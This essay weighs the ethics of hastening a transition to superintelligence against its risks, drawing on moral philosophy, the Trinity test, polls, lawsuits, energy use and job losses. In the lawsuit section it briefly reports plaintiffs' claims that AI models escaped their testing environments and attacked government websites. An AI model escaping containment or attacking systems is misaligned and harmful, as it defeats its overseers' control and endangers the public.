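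The comparison with the surgeon also leaves out the reason for a pause. If the operation might kill everyone in the hospital, someone who stops the surgeon is protecting the other patients.

James Rachels argued that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels concluded that if Jones is as bad as Smith, killing is no worse than letting die. Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how strong a justification each act needs. Smith and Jones had no justification, so they can be equally wicked even if killing is usually harder to justify.

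Quinn also argued that harming people should be harder to justify, because if others may kill a person whenever they would gain more than that person loses, the person's body belongs to the community rather than to that person. The lottery treats people's bodies this way, taking 97 lives in every hundred because the other three people gain more years than the 97 lose.

In an example from Frances Kamm, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander could turn it onto a track where it would kill five others. Kamm thinks the bystander must leave it alone. If she is right, hastening a transition has to save more people than it kills to be justified. But many people think the bystander may turn the trolley if only one person is on the other track, so the priority of not killing may be fairly weak. Thomson, who devised the bystander version, eventually decided that turning the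 trolley onto one person was also wrong. She argued that few bystanders would turn it onto themselves, so they aren't entitled to turn it onto a stranger. AI developers would at least share the risk of extinction, but not the losses of the people whose work they automate.

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost anything people do may cause unforeseeable harm in the far future, so if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, people should apparently do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh's reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, depends on whether an act, judged beforehand, raises anyone's risk of harm. As far as anyone can tell, a trip to the shops doesn't raise the risk for anybody in 2150, but launching a system that has a one in five chance of killing everyone clearly raises it for a healthy child.

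### When the stakes are high enough

Few people think side constraints hold whatever the consequences. Many who would refuse to kill one innocent person to save five would do it to save a million. Robert Nozick, a leading defender of side constraints, left open whether people may break them to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

However, advocates of a transition can claim that its benefits exceed almost any threshold. Suppose killing one person is permissible if it saves at least 1,000. If developing cures a year earlier would save 60 million lives, developers could kill up to 60,000 people to achieve that. If future people count too, there may be 10<sup>23</sup> lives at stake. Even a one in a billion chance of saving them is worth 10<sup>14</sup> lives in expectation, which would permit 100 billion killings, more than ten times the number of people alive.

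A constraint that can be overridden this easily protects nobody. Its defenders could allow exceptions only when a disaster is close and probable and nothing milder would prevent it. They could also allow exceptions only to prevent disasters, not to gain benefits. This would rule out harming people to settle other galaxies, but hardly rule out harming them to prevent 60 million deaths a year, which would count as a disaster if people weren't so used to them.

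Larry Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000, nobody may kill one person to save 999, but the killing becomes permissible when one more person wanders into danger. Someone who wanted to save the 999 would even have a reason to push another person into danger. The usual answer is that the threshold is vague, like the line between a hill and a mountain. That seems right, but it leaves a wide range of doubtful cases, and the people who decide whether the transition falls above the threshold may be the ones who want to build the technology.

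### Whether benefits to different people add up

Counting lives against a threshold still assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarians apply to a whole society a way of choosing that suits a single person. A patient may accept a painful operation for the sake of healthy years later, because the same person gets both. If the healthy years go to someone else, the person in pain gets nothing in return. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick similarly argued that there is no "social entity" that undergoes a sacrifice for its own good, only separate people, some of whom are used for the benefit of others.

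Bostrom's comparison with surgery treats humanity as one patient. This matters little if everyone faces the same risks and gets the same reward, but it is seriously misleading if some people die or lose their livelihoods while others live for centuries.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon describes a man called Jones who is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. His rescuers can't free him without interrupting a World Cup match that has an hour left. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint that compares with his.

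But a complete ban on adding up smaller harms would go too far, because it would mean saving one person from death rather than a million people from losing both legs. Many philosophers therefore accept limited aggregation. As Tomi Francis describes this view, many somewhat less serious harms can outweigh a serious one, but no number of trivial harms can. On this view, cures for deadly or disabling diseases could count against deaths during a transition, but cheaper goods and better entertainment could not, even if billions of people enjoyed them.

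Consequentialists reply that the limit can't be drawn consistently. Suppose a thousand people losing a leg is worse than one death, a thousand people losing a hand is worse than one person losing a leg, and so on down to a mild headache in twelve steps. Then 10<sup>36</sup> headaches are worse than a death. A defender of limited aggregation has to reject one of the steps or deny that they combine. But nobody's intuition about a number that large is very reliable.

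Alastair Norcross argues that most people already trade a few deaths for many small benefits. Lower speed limits would save lives, but most people prefer the convenience of driving faster. A contractualist can answer that each driver also gains from the higher limit and faces only a tiny risk. This answer works less well for pedestrians, who bear some of the risk and get little of the convenience.

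Consequentialists also deny that adding up benefits ignores individuals. They count every person's life equally, and argue that if we refuse to add, the second, third and thousandth person in danger make no difference to what we should do. Jones's interests may take priority over those of the football viewers, but it is much harder to say that they take priority over those of a thousand people with cancer.

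Frick's example of a trapped miner shows how difficult this becomes when the beneficiaries face only a risk. Rescuers can save the miner from certain death, or spend the money on reducing 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but on the ex ante view the rescuers should save the trapped miner, because no other miner's claim to a two-point reduction in risk is as strong as his claim to his life. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and even Frick thinks the theory is too extreme if it still favours the trapped miner.

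A health service faces a similar choice if it has to decide between treating a dying patient and funding AI that might cure thousands later. Francis thinks the ex ante view gives known victims too much priority, and that one should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than certain harm to a few. This supports advocates of speed who insist that the unidentified people in the "invisible graveyard" count. But the miners' example stipulates how much the safety work would reduce the risk, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for cures that AI has yet to find. Rüger points out that even with the stipulated figure, the chance that the work would save at least two lives among 100 miners is only about 60%.

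### Earlier generations and later ones

The people harmed and the people who benefit may also live at different times. In his "Idea for a Universal History" (1784), Immanuel Kant found it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones, working on a building in which only the last will have the good fortune to live. He thought this was unavoidable if human beings die but humanity is to develop its abilities fully. But he was describing what he took to be nature's plan. He also held that no one may use other people merely as means, so a government can't cite him to justify making people toil for its own plans.

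Rawls thought that unease about this arrangement was natural but misplaced, because people can help later generations but not earlier ones. They can still choose a fair rate of saving. Under his just savings principle, the fair rate is the one people would agree to if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. A poor generation would save little and a richer one more, and once a society had secured just institutions, it would have no duty to keep getting richer.

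Rawls's just savings principle forbids a generation to use up what it inherited, and it forbids demanding great sacrifices from poor people to make their much richer descendants richer still. Suppose a government could cut today's incomes by a fifth so that people a century from now would be 60 times as rich as we are instead of 50 times. A utilitarian might approve because many later generations would enjoy the gain, even if an extra dollar matters far less to the rich. Rawls would reject the cut, and Karl Popper also opposed making one generation suffer for the sake of the next.

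The principle is less clear about cures. Rawls didn't think a just society had to be very wealthy, but people who die at forty of a curable disease lack something more basic than luxury. Advocates of a transition could reasonably describe medical research as fair saving, but they would find it much harder to describe a large risk of extinction that way, since it endangers the later generations the saving is meant to benefit.

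Later people can't compensate earlier ones who have died. A family ruined in the 1840s got nothing from the cheap clothes of the 1950s. A government can partly get around this by borrowing against future growth to pay people now, including workers who lose their jobs. If the transition happened within ten years, many who suffered from it would also live to enjoy the results, unlike Kant's builders, who worked on a house that only later generations would live in. But at the present death rate, about 600 million people would die during those ten years.

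### Ivan Karamazov's child and Omelas

In Fyodor Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan asks his brother Alyosha to imagine designing a world in which everyone will be happy. To build it, Alyosha must torture one small child to death. Alyosha says he wouldn't agree to be the architect. Ivan then asks whether the people he was building it for would accept happiness on those terms, and Alyosha says he can't believe they would.

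In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), a city's happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy basement. If anyone comforted the child, the city would lose everything that makes it good. All the citizens learn this when they are young. Most come to accept it, but a few leave the city, each alone, and never return.

A consequentialist who accepts the terms of these stories must say that Alyosha should build and that the people of Omelas are right to leave the child where it is. A side constraint forbids the torture because Ivan's architect uses the child as a means, though a constraint with a threshold might permit it for the happiness of all humanity. Limited aggregation protects the child in Omelas less than one might expect, because the city would lose its good harvests and the health of its children if it helped the child, so some of the citizens'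 claims are serious too.

Ex ante reasoning has an even less welcome implication for Omelas. If the city had 100,000 people and chose the child by lottery, each newborn would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being confined to the basement and otherwise a wonderful life. A parent who thought only of the baby might well accept those odds. But the child in the basement would still suffer for everyone else's benefit, and it is hard to believe that a fair lottery would make this acceptable. Most people's reaction to Omelas therefore counts against judging by people's prospects alone.

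But the stories leave out much of what makes a technological transition hard to judge. In both, the happiness is certain and nothing else could produce it, whereas a real developer has to show that the technology will work and that the harm is needed. The child gains nothing, while a worker who loses a job to AI might later be cured of a disease with its help. The misery in Omelas also has to last as long as the city's happiness, but advocates of a transition usually expect its harms to end.

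Advocates of speed can also point out that refusing wouldn't protect every child. If Alyosha turns down Ivan's offer, many children will go on suffering in the world as it is. A child who dies of leukaemia because a cure came late is as innocent as the child in the Omelas basement. Someone who opposes haste because of Omelas has to explain why the first child's death is easier to justify than the second child's suffering, and will probably need the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

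Le Guin's dissenters can give up the city's happiness and go somewhere its bargain doesn't apply, but people who rejected the terms of a transition to superintelligence would have nowhere to go.

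## Imposing risk on everyone without their consent

A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation risks their own life, but the head of an AI company who launches a dangerous system also risks the lives of about eight billion other people and has asked almost none of them. Even if the odds are good, the argument also depends on premise 6, that someone is entitled to take this risk.

### The taxi and the bridge

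Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives as a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. If each passenger has 40 years left, the jump would shorten each one's expected life by about 146 days, so any sane passenger would refuse.

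Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether OpenAI should release its model GPT-5. The cases differ in that nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, far more is at stake on both sides, and the driver asks permission. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

His claim that the possible harm is many orders of magnitude greater than the hoped-for benefit is plausible for one more chatbot, but not for superintelligence if Bostrom's assumptions are right. Success would then give the average person 1,360 extra years of life, and failure would take away 40, so the size of the stakes supports his argument less than he thinks. A passenger might accept a 1% risk on those terms, but the driver would still have to ask, and another passenger could refuse.

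### How much risk, and how often

Häggström would accept a small enough risk. Anyone who crosses a street has some minute chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and he wouldn't object to a model with a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of ending civilisation. A one-in-a-million chance would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He doesn't treat that figure as decisive, because he distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

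The computer scientist Scott Aaronson introduced the "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?*, which he wrote in February 2023 while working at OpenAI. A person's Faust parameter is the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström describes the parameter more broadly, as the extinction risk below which Aaronson sees no good enough reason to halt AI development.

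The 2% risk of extinction that Aaronson would accept means 160 million expected deaths. In the legend, Faust bargained with only his own soul, whereas this gamble would risk everyone's life. Aaronson's willingness to take it doesn't entitle him to make that choice for people who care less about quantum gravity than he does.

Häggström also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Suppose there are 35 releases, each with a separate 2% risk. The chance of surviving them all is

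0.98<sup>35</sup> ≈ 0.49,

so the chance of catastrophe is about 51%. To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If they all depend on one fact, such as whether current training methods produce AI that does what people intend, then each safe release is evidence that the next will be safe too, and the total risk is lower than 51%. But later models are more capable, so the risk per release could rise. A run of safe releases is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems, because even at 2% each, twelve releases in a row would pass without catastrophe about 78% of the time.

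Even if each company's latest model adds only a little risk, people could end up facing a total risk that nobody chose. A limit on acceptable risk therefore has to apply to the combined risk from all companies.

### The Trinity test

A small group of scientists faced a decision of this kind while developing the atomic bomb. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realised that the bomb would create heat unprecedented on Earth, and worried that it could start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how Robert Oppenheimer took this worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending humanity. Further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that the reaction couldn't happen.

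Nautilus repeats a less absolute version of the story from a 1959 magazine article, in which Compton would let the project go ahead if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that limit allowed up to about 7,000 expected deaths.

The physicists exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test, in July 1945. The report Häggström quotes on the danger dates from 1946, though he writes as if they already had it before the test. In it, Teller and his co-authors concluded that burning nitrogen wouldn't spread through the atmosphere, even on extravagant assumptions about how easily nitrogen reacts, because hot air would radiate energy away faster than the reaction produced it. But they left open a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and called further work "highly desirable". A 1979 study ruled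 out a spreading reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans under any circumstances.

The danger was never real, but in 1945 the physicists could judge it only by their calculations, and Ord doubts that these were reliable enough. For the Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists at Los Alamos assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed a great deal, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted, even though they had spent much longer on that calculation than on the one about the atmosphere. An estimate of three in a million is worth little if there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind it contains a serious mistake.

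A handful of scientists made the judgement in secret, for a country that badly wanted the bomb, and nobody outside the project reviewed their work. Ord argues that no single nation, let alone a few scientists, should have decided for humanity that the checks had been thorough enough. They could hardly have consulted the world without telling Germany about the bomb, but he suggests that a separate team could have repeated the analysis and another could have argued against going ahead. German physicists had a similar worry about a runaway chain reaction. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, discussed it with Hitler, but a head of government's knowledge of the risk didn't give him the world's permission to take it.

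Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI reported that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and added that further research was needed. AI executives now give risk estimates for the technology as a whole that are far above Compton's limit. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", which is more than 80,000 times Compton's three in a million. Amodei's estimate covers the whole future of AI rather than a single launch, and it includes outcomes in which not everyone dies, but neither difference comes close to explaining a gap that large. AI companies also have less excuse than the physicists for not consulting the public, since they already discuss these dangers openly.

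### Why medical consent doesn't transfer

Before an operation, a surgeon explains the risks and the patient can refuse. Häggström says it seems wrong at first glance for Altman to risk Häggström's life without this kind of informed consent. But he finds informed consent hard to apply to a project that affects everybody, and he draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to explain why.

If each person has a veto, any large project becomes impossible. Even if 99.9999% of the world agreed to a launch, 8,000 people would refuse, and any one of them could stop it. The same rule would have stopped most of the technology that made people richer. But Hansson objects to calling an arrangement informed consent if people have no veto, because they have lost the right to opt out.

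The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong has discussed this problem for geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. Unlike a patient who refuses surgery, someone who objects to geoengineering would still have to live with its effects. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy to superhuman AI, since both could have enormous effects on nearly everyone.

Consent also has to be informed, which is difficult here. A surgeon can tell a patient how earlier operations went, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before, and experts who have studied the question for years give widely different estimates of the risk.

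### What could take the place of individual consent

Häggström proposes collective consent instead. In 2025 he called for elections with well-informed voters and AI risk at the centre of the campaign. In his later criticism of Bostrom, he asked for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

Even if 60% of the world agreed to a launch, it would put 3.2 billion people at risk without their consent. Democracies often impose risks on minorities, for example when they go to war, but voters can usually remove a government that chose badly. They couldn't do that after a launch that killed everyone. About three in ten people alive are children, who couldn't vote on the launch even though they would have the most years of life to lose.

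But voting also keeps the most optimistic party from deciding for everyone, which Ord points out is what happens when several parties can each act alone. If nine developers put the risk at 30% and a tenth puts it at 1%, the tenth launches. Ord cites work by Bostrom and others showing that the parties do better if they vote or use the median estimate. The physicists Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi and Teller did something like this in March 1939, when they disagreed about keeping their results secret. A vote among developers would correct for one company's overconfidence, but it would not give the public a say.

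Showing that a risk would be reasonable to accept is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that anyone has accepted it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Doctors do rely on hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious accident victim, because she would agree if she could. An advocate of speed could similarly argue that a launch needs no vote because people would agree to it if they understood how many years they stood to gain. But the people exposed to AI are conscious and could be asked. Whether they would agree also depends on what the advocate assumes they want, since even a modest concern for future generations makes the best wait in Bostrom's model much longer.

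Hansson has proposed that people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly fits, since each driver endangers others and gets to travel in return. With superintelligence, someone with 40 years left who faces a 20% risk of death would need success to give them at least 50 years to break even, because 0.8 × 50 = 40. A child with 70 years left would need 87.5. Bostrom's 1,400 years easily meets this condition, but only for people who can be sure of getting the treatments, and nothing yet guarantees them to a farmer in Malawi. The farmer also imposes no comparable risk on the developers, so the arrangement lacks the reciprocity that makes traffic seem fair.

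Compensation works well for many harms. A factory that pollutes a river can pay the people downstream, and an AI company could pay workers whose jobs it automates. But extinction would leave nobody to pay, so people would have to be paid in advance. Jones uses an American valuation that puts a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 per person. Paying that to eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, roughly seven times the world's yearly output. Many poor people would accept far less, but it would hardly be fair to pay them less because they are poor.

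### Delay without consent

Advocates of speed can reply that a delay would also be imposed without consent, since supporters of a pause haven't asked the people who would die during it whether they would rather take the gamble. When people ask what right OpenAI had to release its models, Aaronson asks what right earlier entrepreneurs had to release the printing press, electric power and cars, and what right anyone would have to take AI away now.

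This reply has force because, as Bostrom argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the old, the sick and the poor have the most reason to want an early launch. Bostrom notes that although poor countries have younger populations, people in rich countries live so much longer that they still have more years left on average. A pause that healthy people in rich countries chose for safety could therefore do the most harm to people who had no part in choosing it.

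Bostrom adds in a footnote that what people say they want may not match these interests. An old man may think AI is more dangerous than Bostrom does, and he may also misunderstand what is good for him. This mismatch is a small complication for a calculation of welfare but matters much more for an argument about consent, because an old man who has said he doesn't want the gamble hasn't consented to it, however many years the model predicts he would gain.

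However, consent can't settle the matter by itself. If each person could veto both a launch and any further delay, nothing would be permissible, because not launching means delaying. Anyone who supports a veto over launching has to explain why people shouldn't also have one over waiting.

The usual explanation relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, under which putting people in danger requires their permission but leaving them in a danger they already face does not. The distinction seems right on this point. A company that decides not to develop a drug doesn't need permission from everyone who might have taken it, though a government that bans willing developers from making it needs more justification.

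Some countries let dying patients try unproven drugs, which seems acceptable partly because the patient bears most of the risk. If people could launch a superintelligence that endangered only volunteers, respect for consent would strongly favour letting them. But a dying man cannot take this gamble without also risking the lives of his neighbour's children. Endangering them in the hope of saving him is different from denying him that chance, even though he may lose as much by waiting as they would lose in a failed launch.

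He may still be owed something. Robert Nozick argued that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety should compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. His example was a person with epilepsy who isn't allowed to drive. By the same reasoning, a society that paused AI to protect itself would owe something to people who might have lived longer without the pause. It could spend much more on medical research that doesn't need superintelligence and give dying patients earlier access to new treatments.

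### What people say they want

Polls can't give consent on anyone's behalf, but they show that a claim to have Americans' consent isn't believable. In a national AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026; Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Eight in ten also thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control.

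Other polls dealt more directly with superintelligence. In a survey described in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in developing it until safety was proven. Nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development.

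The wording "until safety is proven" matters a great deal because it sets a standard that no powerful technology could strictly meet and leaves out the benefits people would give up while waiting. Someone can also think AI is moving too fast and still want superintelligence eventually. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about its scientific advances. Those views are much closer to supporting a careful transition than to rejecting the whole idea.

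Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but a computer scientist commenting on the results said people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. The poll also found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

None of these results shows what people would choose if a pollster offered them a stated chance of death and a stated number of extra years of life, so we can't use them to judge whether Häggström is right that most people would find Bostrom's gamble mad. They also cover only Americans, about 4% of the people at risk. An American company that wanted to claim the world's consent would need evidence from other countries too, and the evidence from its own country mostly counts against consent.

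### Lawsuits against the developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to Swenson, they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. In their complaint, quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they argue that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all".

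The plaintiffs are suing under California's law against unfair business practices, and they accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, a harm to the health or enjoyment of the public at large. This is fairly close to a complaint about consent, since people have to put up with a nuisance whether or not they agreed to it. As evidence, the plaintiffs cite the executives' own warnings and incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and attacked government websites. They also say the threat has forced them to divert resources from their other work.

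An executive who has publicly warned that AI could destroy civilisation can't easily tell a court that the danger is imaginary. The companies could still argue that a possible future catastrophe is not a legal nuisance, and that an order to stop would deprive the public of benefits as well as protect it from risks.

States have asked for narrower orders. Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reported in November that the request was still pending. Eight other states want to ban OpenAI's self-improving models unless the company can ensure the models are aligned with human values. The orders would put the burden of proof on the developer, where Häggström thinks it belongs, and would leave a later launch possible.

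A judge in San Francisco has no mandate from the world either, and would be deciding for dying patients in Lagos as well as children in California. But a court hears both sides in public and has to give reasons for its decision, which a higher court can overturn, whereas the physicists who cleared the Trinity test answered to nobody outside their project.

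## Whether the harms are needed to reach the promised future

A surgeon may have to open a patient's chest to repair the heart, but the success of the operation doesn't excuse an infection from dirty instruments. In the same way, a transition whose benefits outweigh all its harms justifies only the harms it requires. That is premise 4, and one can test it by asking three questions about any particular harm:

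1. Does the harm, or the activity that causes it, help to bring about the good?
2. Is there a less harmful way to reach the same good at about the same time?
3. Could the people who gain compensate the people who lose, and will they?

The harm done by tools that undress people in photographs is unnecessary, because no cure depends on those tools. A data centre needs electricity, but its owner may be able to get it from a cleaner source. Failing to compensate people for a loss is a further harm, so it has to be necessary too. Someone may unavoidably lose a job to a new machine, but they rarely have to lose their home as a result.

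### Potential and actual compensation

Suppose a translation program puts ten translators out of work, and each loses $40,000 a year, or $400,000 in all. The program's 10,000 customers each save $60 a year, or $600,000 in all. If every customer gave the translators $40 a year, the translators would recover all their lost income, and each customer would still be $20 a year better off.

Economists call this a potential Pareto improvement, because the winners could fully compensate the losers and still gain. It becomes an actual Pareto improvement only if the customers pay that compensation. If they don't, the total gain is still $200,000, but ten people have lost their livelihoods.

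Nicholas Kaldor, one of the economists who proposed judging policies by whether the winners could compensate the losers, wrote in 1939 that whether they should actually do so was a political question. Amartya Sen later objected that the test is either unnecessary or unconvincing. If the winners pay, the test isn't needed to show that nobody has lost, and if they don't, the translators are still worse off. Altman expects that a richer world could afford new policies, which is a claim about potential compensation. A displaced worker still needs to know who will pay and when.

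### Electricity for data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. It projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's total. Its more recent projection for 2030 is about 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). These figures cover all data centres, including those that stream films and store email, but AI accounts for most of the growth. The agency also forecasts that data centres' carbon dioxide emissions will rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*).

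AI needs electricity, so some of this harm is necessary, but the electricity doesn't have to come from gas. Many American developers plan to burn natural gas on site because they would otherwise wait years for a grid connection, so the pollution is partly a result of their hurry. Even then, gas may not save them much time. The IEA calculates that reliable gas power on site requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, and gas turbines are in short supply.

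In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan describes Boxtown, a largely Black, working-class part of Memphis where Elon Musk's AI company emits 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other hazardous pollutants into the air residents breathe. A resident with asthma could fairly ask why the company didn't wait for cleaner power or pay for better pollution controls.

Higher electricity bills are easier to prevent. A large new customer can even lower prices where a grid has spare capacity, and where it doesn't, regulators can charge data centres for the new power lines and plants they need. Those charges would be actual compensation, paid in advance by the people who gain.

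### Whether more AI will solve climate change

Some advocates argue that AI will offset its emissions many times over. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it". He concluded, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it" (ITPro). Marcus points out in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies. Elsayed-Ali (2025) recalls that Altman had listed "fixing the climate" among AI's future triumphs a month before Schmidt's remarks, and notes that Google's emissions had risen by 48%.

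More modest versions of the claim have been quantified. Brandt and Lesser (2023), Google's head of sustainability and the chair of Boston Consulting Group, called support for AI potentially "one of the most impactful climate actions we can take today". Their organisations had estimated the emissions savings, as had Microsoft with the consultancy PwC. Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) make their own estimate in *Green and intelligent*, and object that companies selling AI carried out both earlier studies, without peer review or full disclosure of their methods. The IEA's *AI and climate change* offers another estimate.

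| Estimate | Yearly saving, billion tonnes | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and PwC | 1–2.5 | 2030 | Farming, water, energy and transport |
| Google and BCG | 2.6–5.3 | 2030 | Whole economy |
| Stern and colleagues | 3.2–5.4 | 2035 | Power, food and road transport |
| IEA | 1.4 | 2035 | Wide use of existing AI applications |

(The IEA's figure is for carbon dioxide alone, and the others include further greenhouse gases. The range for Stern's study comes from LSE, the university where he works.)

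All four savings are much larger than the emissions from data centres, which the IEA put at 0.18 billion tonnes in its 2025 analysis. But the savings depend on people adopting what AI could make possible. In the study by Stern and colleagues, AI helps to balance wind and solar power, develop meat substitutes that taste better and make shared cars more convenient, but people still have to eat the substitutes and share the cars. The IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure wide adoption of the applications it studied, and that their total effect could be marginal.

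Savings can also lead people to use more energy. If self-driving cars are cheap and pleasant, some bus passengers will switch to them. Stern and colleagues leave out such rebound effects. In its 2026 analysis, the IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save energy equal to about 3% of world consumption by 2035. It also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4%, which alone might cancel the saving.

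Even if everything went well, the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes would be a useful contribution but only about 4% of the 35 billion tonnes that the world emitted from burning fuel in 2024.

These savings don't require superintelligence either. The energy analyst Ketan Joshi examined 154 claims about AI's climate benefits for a group of environmental organisations. *The AI climate hoax*, Joshi's report, concludes that most of the benefits come from older and smaller systems, such as those that forecast the wind, while most of the new harm probably comes from generative AI, which produces text and pictures. CAAD's *36% of claims that AI benefits the climate did not cite any* adds that only 26% of the claims cited academic papers. CAAD campaigns against climate disinformation and helped pay for the work. A claim without a citation can also still be true. But the distinction between kinds of AI matters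 because a company can't use the savings from a wind forecast to justify the emissions from a video generator.

The IEA's estimate explicitly leaves out breakthroughs, so Schmidt could fairly reply that superintelligence might discover something far better, such as a very cheap battery. But he himself said that the world isn't organised to meet its goals. The energy companies the IEA surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to using AI, and fragmented data also holds them back. A better battery wouldn't remove those barriers, although it would make many other decisions easier.

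Betting on a breakthrough is a fairly small risk if the bet covers only data centres' own emissions, which were about 0.5% of the total from burning fuel. It becomes reckless if governments stop cutting the other 99.5% because a breakthrough might come.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The harm to workers is harder to measure. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The report found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

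AI is a possible cause, but so are other changes since the pandemic began. Many companies hired heavily in 2021 and may have ended up with more office staff than they wanted. The US Federal Reserve then raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to almost 5% a year later, which made expansion more expensive. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have used it to replace anyone.

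Comparing jobs that use a lot of AI with jobs that use little is a better way to isolate its effect. Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, did this for 321 occupations in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, using records of what people ask Claude to do. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations with heavy use, relative to the others, and the lowest earners lost most. They estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers. They found no detectable effect on employment. Their data end in 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of the much stronger models of 2026.

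Some of this loss may help to bring about the promised future, since AI companies can fund research with what they earn from automating offices. But some automation replaces workers without raising productivity much. Economists call this "so-so automation". An example is a telephone menu that saves a company a few wages and wastes its customers' time. Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh (2025) draw on this idea in *AI for Just Work* to argue that job losses depend on what developers choose to build. Developers could build more tools that help people do their work or create new tasks for them. Advocates of speed can fairly answer that a general model can both replace workers and help them, and its developer doesn't control which use an employer prefers.

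New jobs could make up for many of the losses, but not for workers who can't afford to retrain. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, expect that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only about one in seven workers could do so with little or no retraining. The declining jobs are mostly badly paid office, shop and transport work, while many of the growing ones require a certificate.

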